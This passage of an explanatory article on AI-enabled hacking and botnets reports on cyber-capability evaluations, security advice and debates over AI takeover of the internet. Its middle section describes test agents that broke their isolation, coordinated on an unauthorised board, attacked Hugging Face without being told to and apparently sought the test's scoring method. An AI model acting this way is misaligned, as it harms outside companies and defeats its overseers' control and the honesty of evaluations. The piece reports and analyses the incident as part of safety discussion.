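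Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less one-sided result from a test on real products. The model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, some in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. It is evidently better at breaking into a company through a chain of ordinary mistakes than at finding the rare exploit that would open millions of machines at once. The second ability would matter more for a very large botnet.

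The autumn reports support Hutchins's advice better than his assessment of the threat. Like him, the NCSC recommends basic security measures, and one of its technology chiefs, David Chismon, doubts that autonomous AI defences are mature enough to rely on. But the NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems exposed to the internet within hours rather than days. Hardening a network in advance will not achieve that, so defenders still need to respond quickly to new flaws. Neither kind of advice helps protect home routers and cameras unless the manufacturer or internet provider acts on it.

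### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The clearest case of AI agents attacking a real company without being told to came in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been told to hack, but no one had told them to attack Hugging Face.

METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. In METR's reconstruction, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the agents faced an impossible task, looked for a way out and ended up working together.

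Botnets normally coordinate through a channel that someone designed, but here hundreds of agents coordinated without anyone having planned it. A shared board still has the same weakness as a control server, because anyone who finds it can read it or close it.

The agents did not create a lasting botnet. They were running in OpenAI's test and needed the company's model for every step, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the test and cutting off the model. Defenders can't shut down an ordinary botnet this way, so the incident is weak evidence about whether they could contain agents running on hijacked machines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also says that the company restarted a large, paused training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

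OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond what it is supposed to do when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so in 48.2 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI modelled the test on a known incident, and agents may go wrong in ways the test doesn't cover.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concluded from the incident that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could build a botnet capable of "taking over the entire internet". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, who called this "not a credible warning". Martin objected that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, or how the botnet would persist and escape the police.

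Those are the right questions, and the Hugging Face incident answers at most the first, for one company. The questions may still have answers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told Johnson's readers that he sees "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models copying themselves into the wild, because they need what are in effect supercomputers. That is a strong objection to those models spreading themselves, but it does not apply to the laboratory worm's model, which needed a single data-centre GPU, or to a leading model that delegates the work to a smaller model.

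### Botnets that nobody has found

These counts include only botnets that someone has found. AI could be helping operators hide their botnets while the figures stay the same, or even improve because the hidden botnets are no longer counted.

Researchers can estimate part of what they miss by comparing two lists of control servers. Suppose two organisations each find 10,000 servers, and 5,000 are on both lists. If the searches are independent, this overlap suggests that each found about half of all the servers, so the total is about 20,000. But the searches are rarely independent, because both organisations tend to find the same noisy servers. The estimate is then too low, and it excludes any server that neither method could detect.

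Investigators have a similar problem recognising when attackers have used AI. The FBI lists the word "artex" in web requests and file names as one sign of an ARTEX attack, but an attacker can quickly remove it. Detected cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. But Hutchins points out that any attack involving AI makes headlines, unlike ordinary attacks, so news coverage can make AI seem more common than it is.

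The timing of the data is a more temporary problem. Spamhaus's latest count ends in June, and the NCSC saw the rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September. The count for the second half of 2026 will be the first in the series to cover that rise. Even a sharp increase would not by itself show that AI was the cause, because the count also rose by 24 percent in the second half of 2025, when there was much less sign of attackers using AI this way.
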